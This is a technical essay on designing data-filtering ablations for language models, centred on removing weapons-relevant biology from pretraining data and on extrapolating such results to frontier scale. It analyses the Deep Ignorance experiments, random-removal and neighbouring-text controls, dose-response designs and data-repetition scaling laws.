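# Designing data filtering ablations for language models and extrapolating their results to frontier scale

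## What a filtering ablation measures

A data filtering ablation is an experiment that measures how removing certain text from the training data affects a language model's capabilities. Researchers train two or more models in the same way, except that they withhold the text from some of them, and then compare what the models can do. Any difference beyond chance comes from the difference in text. In AI safety, the withheld text usually concerns something dangerous, most often biology relevant to weapons. Researchers hope that a model trained without it will be of little help to anyone who wants to cause harm.

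It matters a lot whether filtering works. The UK government's AI Security Institute observed in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can then download and alter. But the public experiments only go up to models with about 7 billion weights, and the models that cause the most concern are much larger.

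### How a language model is trained

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are units of text such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which start out random. A model's size is its number of parameters.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. It runs through a very large collection of text in batches, adjusting the model's parameters after each batch to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and developers usually lower it as training proceeds. Many then add annealing, a final, shorter stage that resets the learning rate and uses more high-quality or specialised text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions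 and declines some requests.

Training text comes in documents, such as web pages or scientific papers, and most filters keep or discard each document whole. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained each model on about 500 billion tokens. The unfiltered collection had about 410 million documents, so the average document was about 1,200 tokens long. The annealing stage added 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and the rest mainly from academic papers, Wikipedia and collections of questions and instructions.

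The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its cross-entropy loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average penalty for the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds a penalty of 0.69 nats; at one tenth the penalty is 2.30. Small differences in the average matter more than they seem to. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats below another's, it gives the actual text about 10% more probability at every token, on a geometric average.

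Researchers count the cost of training in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. For a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6PD.$$

About two of the six operations compute the prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models has 6.86 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs per model. The real runs used about 3.1 × 10²², mainly because the software repeated some calculations to save memory. The formula's estimate is still the right figure to compare across studies because it leaves out such engineering details.

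The same number of FLOPs can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Compute-optimal training, also known as Chinchilla scaling, increases parameters and tokens together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) followed that rule in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, training 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80 tokens per parameter. Two filtering experiments can therefore differ in parameters, in tokens per parameter, or in both, so calling one "bigger" is ambiguous without specifying which.

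### The target effect and the collateral cost

Each training configuration in an ablation is an arm. The simplest design has two, one unfiltered and one filtered. The target domain is the knowledge that the filter is meant to keep out of the model, and the retained domain is the knowledge that the model is meant to keep. Write $M_{r,N}(D)$ for the model of size $N$ that results from applying the training recipe $r$ to the data $D$, and $f(D)$ for the data after filter $f$ has done its work. If $S_T$ and $S_R$ are scores on tests of the target and retained domains, with higher scores better, then

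$$\text{target effect}(f,r,N) = S_T\big(M_{r,N}(D)\big) - S_T\big(M_{r,N}(f(D))\big)$$

$$\text{collateral cost}(f,r,N) = S_R\big(M_{r,N}(D)\big) - S_R\big(M_{r,N}(f(D))\big).$$

When the measure is loss, the order of subtraction is reversed to filtered minus unfiltered. A developer wants a large target effect and a collateral effect near zero. A negative collateral effect means that the filtered model did better than the unfiltered model on the retained domain.

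We can apply these formulas to O'Brien and colleagues' results. Their target test was WMDP-Bio, a public four-option multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, used as a harmless proxy for knowledge about bioweapons. They excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 42.97% right and the strongly filtered model got 35.37%, a target effect of 7.6 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, they scored 44.92% and 43.21%, a collateral loss of 1.7 points. A second filtered model, trained with a more selective filter on the annealing text, showed a target effect of 9.0 points and a collateral loss of 0.1.

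The selective filter looks clearly better when the models choose among four answers, but the strong filter came out ahead, by 11.9 points to 9.6, when the models scored each possible answer separately. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the selectively filtered model beat the unfiltered one by 7 points, which is hard to attribute to reading less biology. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.87% instead of 47.08%, which would cut the gain to about 2 points. Some of these differences between models are no bigger than the noise.

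In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict hidden parts of protein sequences. At 650 million parameters, the target effect was 0.36 to 0.44 nats, depending on the filter and the group of viral proteins tested, while loss on non-viral proteins rose or fell by at most 0.008 nats.

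The formulas carry the labels $f$, $r$ and $N$ because a target effect is specific to one filter, one recipe and one model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) had to change their recipe before they could measure the effect of removing medical knowledge. When they trained on an ordinary web collection, even models of 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the relevant tests, so they switched to a collection with more educational text. With the first collection, even a perfect filter would have shown hardly any target effect, because the unfiltered model would already have scored poorly. O'Brien and colleagues added scientific text to annealing for much the same reason.

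The measured effect also depends on model size. In the protein experiment, filtering reliably worsened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins only in the two largest models. The rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. Researchers who tested only models of up to 150 million parameters might have concluded that the filter had no effect on these predictions.

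### Why released models cannot supply these numbers

Because training models from scratch is expensive and test scores for existing models are easy to find, a researcher might instead compare a released model whose developer filtered its data with one whose developer did not.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a programming model, puts gpt-oss-120b at 86.3% on WMDP-Bio and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 86.4%, each plus or minus nearly two points. These scores can't show whether the filter had no effect or whether gpt-oss would have scored, say, 92% without it, because nobody outside OpenAI has an unfiltered version to test. Llama 4 isn't a clean comparison, since O'Brien and colleagues count Meta among the developers that mention filtering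 harmful content.

Other differences between released models can easily affect scores more than a filter does. On the harder subset of WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues measured 52.4% for Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 64.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This 12-point gap is larger than the target effect of either of their own filters on the same questions. Google also reports filtering, yet Gemma 3 scored 9 points higher than the study's unfiltered model, with fewer parameters. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the higher scores of other developers' models to far more training text and more careful tuning.

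OpenAI researchers made a more careful version of the comparison in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Besides being filtered, gpt-oss's training data had roughly half the usual amount of text from several biology datasets, while the data for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, had not been reduced this way. The researchers gave both models the same extra training against refusals so that a difference in willingness to answer would not distort the scores. The models performed about equally on general tests and on biology, and the researchers concluded that halving the biology text had no substantial effect. They may be right, but halving is a much milder step than removing a subject. They also matched only one stage of post-training, and the models came from different pretraining runs. If gpt-oss's training recipe happened to make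 it learn more from each biology document, that would have hidden a real effect of the halving.

The same gap exists for Evo 2, a released genome model. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Later work showed that fine-tuning on such genomes can improve some of the model's abilities, but, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering.

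Fuller disclosure would help a little. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes the filter in one sentence, as a reuse of the one built for GPT-4o. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists kinds of material its developers filtered out, including duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but gives no quantities. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that companies withhold such details for competitive reasons and for fear of copyright claims. But even a full description of a filter would not reveal its effect, which can only be measured by training the missing arm. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work with O'Brien, bases its causal claims on a comparison of models that had identical parameter counts and training settings and differed only in their data.

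### Three questions and the experiments that bear on them

People who ask whether filtering "works" may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different experiment.

A filtering ablation may test whether a filter works at one model size. That takes two arms, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison for biology at 6.9 billion parameters. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) made it at Anthropic for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using pairs of models whose size they give only as "medium". Accuracy on their target test was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy.

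An ablation can also test whether a filter works better than some alternative. This requires training a separate model for each candidate, because a filter's accuracy at sorting documents is a poor guide to its effect in training. Chen and colleagues found that a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted their test documents best of all the methods they tried. But when they added a prompted classifier as a second step after their fine-tuned one, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford compared discarding whole documents with removing single tokens, and found that at an equal loss on medical text, removing tokens did less damage to biology. The alternative can also include methods other than filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during pretraining.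 At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Filtering alone could do worse in that comparison and still have a large target effect.

The hardest question a filtering ablation may be meant to answer is whether the filter will work in a much larger model. A single pair of models can't settle this, however well matched they are. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) study quality filters, which remove junk text to make models better overall. They argue that filters that help at small scale may do worse than no filter once there is enough compute, because sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. This shows that a result about data can reverse with scale, but it isn't evidence that safety filters fail in large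 models, because the paper was about general performance.

Answering the question requires a size ladder, a series of matched comparisons at increasing model sizes. Rathi and Radford built one from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models range from 8 million to 3 billion. Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, by Anthropic's count, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They expressed their results as a compute ratio, the share of its training compute that the unfiltered model had used when it reached the filtered model's loss.

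To run a filtering ablation, an experimenter first chooses the models, then decides what will replace the removed text and how to keep compute equal between arms. The next decisions are how many runs to do, since a single pair cannot separate a small effect from luck, and which tests to use for each domain. With matched comparisons at several model sizes, the experimenter can measure how the target effect and unwanted side effects change as models grow, fit a curve, and check it against a size held out from the fit. They can also ask what else about a frontier model, besides its size, could make the prediction wrong.

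## Deciding which models to train

A filtered model may score lower on the target domain for reasons other than lost knowledge, and ruling out each one usually means training another model, or arm. Arms are expensive. Each full training run took O'Brien and colleagues about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100s, and their contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000. Their experiment is worth describing in full because they trained enough arms to answer some of the obvious objections but left out a few that would have answered the rest.

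### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues published the study in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models use the architecture of Pythia, an older EleutherAI model, and were trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text before the 50 billion tokens of annealing. The researchers trained until the unfiltered model answered half of the full WMDP-Bio test correctly, then spent the rest of their budget on filtered arms instead of trying to build the best model they could afford.

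O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two steps, a keyword list and a classifier. WMDP-Bio had labelled about 24,000 scientific papers as relevant to the test. To build the keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers and then check each term again. They dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The keyword step flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. On a set of labelled documents, this rule caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

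The classifier checks only the documents that the keyword list flagged, so that the filter can keep those flagged by mistake. It is a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each flagged document, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. Building and running the keyword list and the classifier took less than 1% of the compute of one training run.

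By switching the classifier on or off and moving its threshold, the researchers got three strengths of filter:

- The strong filter removes everything that the keyword list flags, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents.
- The weak filter adds the classifier with a very low threshold, 0.0105, and removed 4.96% of annealing documents.
- The weakest filter raises the threshold to 0.5. It removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents.

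They then combined filters of different strengths across the two stages. The names are somewhat confusing, because the arm labeled "Weak Filter" in the paper's main charts used the strong filter in pretraining and the weak one only in annealing. The table below gives the results by stage, with the weakest filter's scores taken from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Random guessing scores 25% on either version of WMDP-Bio.

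| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Weakest | Weakest | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |
| Strong | Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |

The four arms in the lower rows score about as well as guessing when the options are hidden, but still score 9 to 12 points above guessing when the options are shown. MMLU fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. These scores do not support ranking the four arms, because each is a single run and they differ by less than 3 points on each test in the table.

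Circuit breaking is an alternative to filtering that takes much less compute. It is a kind of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing when a hazardous topic comes up, so it needs no new pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model, and EleutherAI reports that the result scored 29.5% with the options shown and 29.1% with them hidden. With the options shown, it beat every model protected by filtering alone. If the researchers had run only these tests, filtering would have seemed to take far more compute for a similar score.

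The researchers fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further on a smaller body of text. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' target scores unchanged. A harder test used 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still ended below the unfiltered model. For a model of this size, that much fine-tuning takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly 0.06% of the compute used to train it, so compute would not stop anyone from going further. O'Brien and colleagues think that good text would be the bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. In their shorter account, they claim only resistance, which they define as staying below the unfiltered model's score, and say they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on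 good data.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered model scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Training another filtered model would not change this result, because the information comes from the prompt rather than the training data. For a model that can search the web, a large target effect is therefore evidence about what the model learned in training, not about what a user could get from it.

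The choice of target domain matters too. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to get it to comply by putting examples in the prompt. They speculate that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. This explanation fits their results, and it would make an ablation on biology weak evidence about filtering out rudeness or deceit.

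### Removing the same amount of text at random

O'Brien and colleagues tested one rival explanation for the filtered models' lower scores without a new pretraining run. The filters might have removed text that helps models learn to answer multiple-choice questions, which would lower their scores even if it did not reduce their knowledge of the subject. To test this, they trained both the unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 practice questions, after screening the questions with the keyword filter. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them did not change.

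Testing other explanations for a filtered model's lower score requires training another model. The score may have dropped because the model lost what the removed documents taught, or because it had less text to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues kept the number of training tokens equal by repeating some of the remaining text, so their filtered models saw less varied text than the unfiltered one. A random-removal control is trained on data from which the same amount of text has been removed at random. If it scores like the unfiltered model, the loss of text alone doesn't explain the drop.

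*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested which facts an English model learned from further training on Persian text. In one arm, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned the subject of a tested fact, which took out 8.50% of the Persian tokens and lowered accuracy on those facts. In another, they removed 7.79% of the tokens at random but kept the sentences about the facts. Accuracy hardly changed, so they could attribute the drop in the first arm to the missing facts.

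Researchers who select data for quality have for years compared their methods with random selection of the same number of documents. *D4* (2023), a study of how to choose web pages for pretraining, uses this baseline throughout, because a selection method is only useful if it beats random selection.

None of the 18 models that O'Brien and colleagues released is a control trained with randomly chosen documents removed. I don't think this matters much for the target effect, for two reasons. First, scores on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning, moved by less than 2 points in every filtered arm, and mostly by less than 1. If losing text in general had reduced biology scores to the level of guessing, it should have visibly lowered these scores too. Second, the weakest filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter, but produced 59% of the strong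 filter's target effect with the answer options hidden and 65% with them shown. If the amount of missing text had caused the drop, the weakest filter's share should have been far smaller.

The arm with the strong filter at both stages lost 1.7 points on MMLU. The filter may have left less varied text, which a developer can fix by collecting more, or it may have removed harmless science that MMLU covers, which would require a better classifier. The drop could also be due to chance. A random-removal control would distinguish the first two explanations, at least if the researchers had enough runs to detect a difference that small. The study supports the claim that the drop was small but provides little evidence about its cause.

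The control has to match the filtered arm in tokens, because matching by document count can leave the two arms with very different token counts. In the annealing data, a web page averages about 1,220 tokens and an academic entry about 370. The strong filter removed around 8.3 million annealing documents, which would be 6% of the annealing tokens if they were all average academic entries and 20% if they were all average web pages. The true figure depends on the mix of sources and on the length of the removed documents within each source, since a rule that requires two keywords will catch long documents more often than short ones.

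It also helps if the control removes as many tokens from each source as the filters did, choosing documents at random within the source. Most of the documents that the filters removed from the annealing data were academic papers or web pages. If the control removed documents at random from the whole collection, many would come from Flan, a set of instructions and answers that makes up about a third of the annealing documents. The control model might then do worse on test questions simply because it had less practice answering questions.

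### Removing harmless text from the same field

A random-removal control doesn't show why a model trained without text about dangerous biology might do badly on WMDP-Bio. The model may lack the specific facts needed to answer the questions. Because the removed text is mostly general biology, the model may also have a poorer grasp of the surrounding subject and its vocabulary.

The documents that O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed make this a real worry. Random samples of them included a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and an encyclopedia entry for a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19. The weak filter removed all three, even though it kept about half of the documents that the keyword list flagged. In the revised paper, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the removed annealing documents that the classifier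 had scored highest. This restored less of the target score than fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the WMDP papers. So even the most relevant documents that the filter removed seem to have contained fairly little of the knowledge that the test measures.

There is also direct evidence that exposure to text about the field affects the score. O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by adding documents of false biology to the annealing text, hoping that models would learn wrong answers. On most of their tests, the added text raised the filtered models' scores. The false statements can't have taught the models the right answers, but the researchers suspect that the text made them familiar enough with biology to guess better. If adding false biology text can raise a target score, removing harmless biology text can presumably lower it.

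An arm that removes neighbouring text measures this. It loses as much text as the filtered arm, taken from harmless documents in the same field, and keeps the target documents. Let $S_U$, $S_R$, $S_N$ and $S_F$ be the target scores of the unfiltered, random-removal, neighbouring-text and filtered arms. If the last three have all lost the same amount of text, the target effect splits into parts:

$$S_U - S_F = (S_U - S_R) + (S_R - S_N) + (S_N - S_F).$$

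The first bracket is the effect of having less text of any kind. The second is the extra effect of losing text from the field, and the third is the remaining effect, from losing the target documents themselves. For example, with the options hidden, O'Brien and colleagues' scores were 36.3% unfiltered and 24.4% filtered. Suppose a random-removal arm had scored 36.0% and a neighbouring-text arm 32.0% (both invented numbers). Then 0.3 points of the 11.9-point drop would come from quantity, 4.0 from the field and 7.6 from the target documents.

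The same subtraction is at least as useful for tests of the retained domain. If the neighbouring-text arm's score on a general biology test fell as much as the filtered arm's, that would suggest the loss comes from removing harmless documents, which a more precise filter could keep.

O'Brien and colleagues did not include a neighbouring-text arm, although they had already sorted the text for one. In the annealing data, the keyword list flagged 9.36% of documents and the weak filter removed 4.96%. The remaining 4.40% contained vocabulary from the target domain but passed the classifier. Removing those documents and keeping the others would make a neighbouring-text arm of nearly the right size, though the researchers would still have to match the token counts. The pretraining data splits the same way.

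The study's existing arms show that removing neighbouring documents does little once the target documents are gone. Testing whether it would have a large effect while the target documents are still there requires the missing arm. Going from the weak filter to the strong one removes exactly these neighbouring documents. Doing so at both stages took the score from 25.7% to 24.4% with the options hidden, and made no difference with the options shown. But the weakly filtered model already scored at the level of guessing when the options were hidden, so its score had almost no room to fall.

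A finer-grained filter would reduce the problem. For example, the token-level filter that Rathi and Radford tested keeps more of the surrounding text. Some of the tokens that a medical filter removes will still be ordinary science, and the same control would apply to them.

### Filters of several strengths

A single filtered arm shows the target effect at only one level of filtering. Training several arms, with each stronger filter removing everything the weaker ones remove plus more, shows how the effect grows with the amount of text removed. Pharmacologists call this a dose-response curve. If the filters were not nested, a difference between arms could come from the kind of text removed rather than the amount.

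O'Brien and colleagues had such a series, although the paper's main charts show only part of it. The weak filter removes every document that the weakest filter removes, because those documents also score above its threshold. The strong filter removes every document with at least two keywords, which includes everything the weak filter removes. Among the arms with the same filter at both stages, the target effect rose steeply from the weakest filter to the weak one and then flattened. With the options hidden, it was 7.0 points for the weakest filter, 10.6 for the weak and 11.9 for the strong. With the options shown, it was 5.0, 7.7 and 7.6.

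The curve flattens early enough to be useful in practice. In these runs, removing 1% of pretraining documents produced more than half of the available effect, and filtering more heavily than the weak filter added little. A developer who worries about losing harmless science has good reason to be interested in the steep part of the curve, where the study has only one arm. Testing filters that remove 0.1% and 0.3% of documents would help more in finding the best threshold than testing another strong filter.

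O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, came to think that removing too little is the more common problem, because removing nearly a tenth of the documents did so little harm to results on general tests. That seems right for someone who is releasing a model's weights and cares mainly about the target domain. It is less clear for a developer whose customers are biologists, because the evidence comes mostly from broad tests that would not detect a loss of knowledge in a narrow field. They also warn that removing this much data may affect models in ways that standard tests miss.

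A flat curve can also mean that every filter misses the same documents. With the options shown, the filtered models stayed about 10 points above guessing however strong the filter was. Those points may reflect general reasoning, in which case no filter could bring the score lower, or they may reflect target knowledge that was never filtered out. All three filters start from the same keyword list, so they all miss documents that convey target knowledge but use fewer than two of the listed terms. Target knowledge in plain language, or in other languages, may therefore have reached every model in the study. The list's 98% catch rate comes from labelled documents that were largely scientific papers or rewrites of them, and the researchers did not measure the rate on the training data.

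Other experiments suggest that such leaks can matter. In the Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removing only the sentences that contained both halves of a fact left accuracy at 30.1% on a hard version of the test. Removing every sentence about the subject lowered it to 24.4%, close to the 24.1% of the model that had never had the Persian training. After the narrower removal, then, the model was still learning some of the facts from elsewhere. *Rewriting History* (2025), which presents a general method for adding and removing documents about particular facts, found that removal consistently affected learning but did not always prevent it.

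So a dose-response design should include one arm that removes far more than any developer would want to. For biology, that might mean every document that a broad classifier labels as biology. The resulting model's score gives a better estimate of the true floor than 25% does. If this model also scores 34% with the options shown, the leftover points probably don't come from biology text. A score of 27% would mean that the keyword list missed some biology text.

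### Filtering only one stage

The last group of arms tests when to filter. One developer may have already pretrained a model on unfiltered text and want to know if filtering the annealing text would be enough. Another may have filtered the web text and want to know if they can anneal on unfiltered scientific papers. To answer both questions, an experimenter needs all four combinations of filtered and unfiltered text in pretraining and annealing.

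An experiment that filters both stages or neither can't show which stage teaches the model the target domain. If either stage is enough to teach it, filtering only one would achieve almost nothing, while filtering both would have a large effect. If the model learns the domain almost entirely in pretraining, filtering that stage alone would work about as well as filtering both. The experiment would give the same result in both cases.

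O'Brien and colleagues varied the filter's strength between pretraining and annealing, but they never trained a model with only one of the two stages filtered. Their results therefore don't show whether a developer could leave one stage unfiltered. They do compare the strong and weak filters at each stage, and the choice between them seems to make little difference.

The models that EleutherAI saved before annealing help a little. With the options hidden, EleutherAI reports that the unfiltered model scored 36.1% at that point and the strongly filtered one 25.7%. That gap of 10.4 points is most of the final 11.9, so the web text alone had taught the unfiltered model nearly everything that this version of the test could detect. Annealing mattered more with the options shown, raising the unfiltered model from 38.3% to 43.0% and the strongly filtered one from 33.3% to 35.4%. The filtered model's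 gain probably comes from practice on the many questions in the annealing text. The unfiltered model gained 2.6 points more, and may have learned some target biology in annealing or become better at using what it already knew.

These scores don't show what unfiltered annealing would do to a model whose pretraining data was filtered. The annealing mixture has over 11 billion tokens of academic text, the most likely place to find target knowledge, and the model trains on it last, so unfiltered annealing could plausibly restore much of the target score. An arm with strong filtering in pretraining and none in annealing would show whether it does. The reverse arm, with filtering only in annealing, would answer the first developer's question.

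Each of these arms would take about 1,400 GPU-hours at this size if it started from an existing pretrained model, because annealing uses a tenth as many tokens as pretraining. EleutherAI has released the two models they would start from, along with 101 intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) for each pretraining run. *Rewriting History* recommends studying such intermediate steps as well as the final model. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered checkpoints in order would show when their target scores begin to separate, and would only require running the tests.

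### A minimal and a fuller set

I think the smallest set of arms worth publishing is unfiltered, filtered, and a random-removal control matched by tokens and source. Without the control, any loss of retained capabilities is hard to interpret. The other two arms are enough to show that a filtered model scores lower on the target, and the control adds little to that finding when the drop is as large and narrow as the one O'Brien and colleagues found, but nobody knows beforehand that it will be. With enough runs of each arm, the three can show how much more removing these documents lowers the target score than removing other text would, and how much it changes the retained score, at this size and with this recipe. One run of each arm at O'Brien and colleagues' model size would take about 47,000 GPU-hours in total.

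A fuller set adds the neighbouring-text arm, a weaker filter, the very broad filter, and two arms that each filter only one stage of training. The neighbouring-text arm lets the experimenter attribute the loss of capability to removing the target documents rather than to a poorer grasp of biology. The weaker and broader filters help show how selective the filter can be and how much target knowledge gets past it. The one-stage arms help show when in training the developer has to apply the filter.

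The fuller set needs six pretraining runs and eight annealing runs, because the one-stage arms can branch off from existing pretraining runs. Together they take 3.4 trillion tokens, or about 97,000 GPU-hours at 6.9 billion parameters. Counted the same way, the models that O'Brien and colleagues released took about 2.4 trillion tokens, including two annealing runs for the false-biology experiment. Adding the random-removal control would have taken another 550 billion tokens.

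A team without enough compute for this could train the fuller set on small models and only the three basic arms on large ones. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, around half a percent of the compute for one of O'Brien and colleagues' runs, so all the extra arms together would use less compute than a single large run. This approach assumes that the split between quantity, field and target is much the same in small models as in large ones. A larger model might need fewer documents to learn a fact, or be better at inferring it from neighbouring text, in which case the small models would give the wrong split. The most direct check would be to repeat the neighbouring-text arm at one larger size.

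## Replacing removed text and matching compute

After filtering, the experimenter has to decide whether and how to replace the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 8.42% of their pretraining documents. If those documents were of average length, about 458 billion of the 500 billion tokens remained. The experimenter could stop training after those tokens, repeat some of them, or add new text. Another option is to leave the unwanted text in place but prevent the model from learning to predict it. These are all legitimate experiments, but they estimate different things.

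### A shorter run

If nothing replaces the removed text, both models train on the same 458 billion tokens of retained text, and the unfiltered model also trains on the other 42 billion. This is the most direct way to measure the effect of those 42 billion tokens, but part of that effect has nothing to do with their subject. Any English text helps a model learn grammar and common knowledge, and the filtered model trains on 8.42% less text. Few developers would train this way, because they usually have a fixed compute budget and would rather use all of it.

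### Repeating the retained text

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens in total, so their filtered models needed slightly more than one epoch (one full pass through the data). Pretraining for 500 billion tokens on 458 billion distinct tokens takes 1.09 passes. In general, if a filter removes a share $s$ of the tokens, matching one pass over the unfiltered data takes $1/(1-s)$ passes over the filtered data.

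The obvious worry is that a model learns less from text it has already read. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much less. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on data that they repeated for anywhere from one epoch to 1,500. They assumed that each new pass loses a fixed fraction of the value of the pass before it, so the total value is a geometric series. A smooth approximation to the series gives the number of fresh tokens that would have been worth as much:

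$$D' = U + U R_D^*\left(1 - e^{-R_D/R_D^*}\right).$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R_D$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R_D^*$ is a constant that sets how quickly the value fades. A fit to 182 of their runs gave $R_D^* = 15.39$, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the last. However often a model rereads the same text, the text is never worth more than 16.4 times its own length. The effective tokens then go into a Chinchilla-style formula for the loss of a model with $P$ parameters:

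$$L = 1.87 + \frac{521}{P^{0.353}} + \frac{1488}{(D')^{0.353}}.$$

The full law also discounts parameters when a model is too large for its data. By the same fit, 458 billion tokens are enough for a model with about 23 billion parameters, so the discount doesn't apply to a model with 6.9 billion.

For the strong filter, $R_D$ is 0.092 and $D'$ is 499.87 billion. Repetition wastes the equivalent of 0.13 billion of the 500 billion tokens, which raises the predicted loss by about 0.00001 nats. If a filter removed half the data, the model would make two full passes over 250 billion tokens. These would be equivalent to 492 billion fresh tokens, and the predicted loss would rise by 0.0006 nats. Stopping after one pass would raise it much more, by about 0.0035 nats with the strong filter and 0.031 nats with half the data removed.

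The 2023 law has not held up perfectly. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and found that it underestimates the loss when repetition is heavy. One reason is that the formula lets the value of repeated text fall to zero but never below, whereas real models can overfit and get worse. They also found that larger models overfit faster. Their simplest alternative counts repeated tokens at full value and then adds a penalty of

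$$0.023 \times R_D \times \frac{P}{U}.$$

On their multi-epoch runs, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, against 58% for the older one. A version with four fitted constants did better still. They also noted that the constants 521 and 1488 came from a different laboratory's runs and fitted the 2023 models rather poorly, even without any repetition. When they refitted everything to the 2023 runs, $R_D^*$ rose to 23.8, compared with 7.75 on their own data.

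None of this changes the answer for a safety filter. The table gives the predicted rise in loss for a 6.86-billion-parameter model when its 500 billion training tokens include repeats, compared with training on 500 billion fresh tokens.

| Formula | Filter removes 8.42% | Filter removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 law, original constants | 0.00001 nats | 0.0006 nats |
| 2023 law, refitted to the same runs | 0.00001 nats | 0.0006 nats |
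| 2026 law, one constant | 0.00003 nats | 0.0006 nats |
| 2026 law, four constants | 0.00001 nats | 0.001 nats |
| No repetition, shorter run (2023 law) | 0.0035 nats | 0.031 nats |

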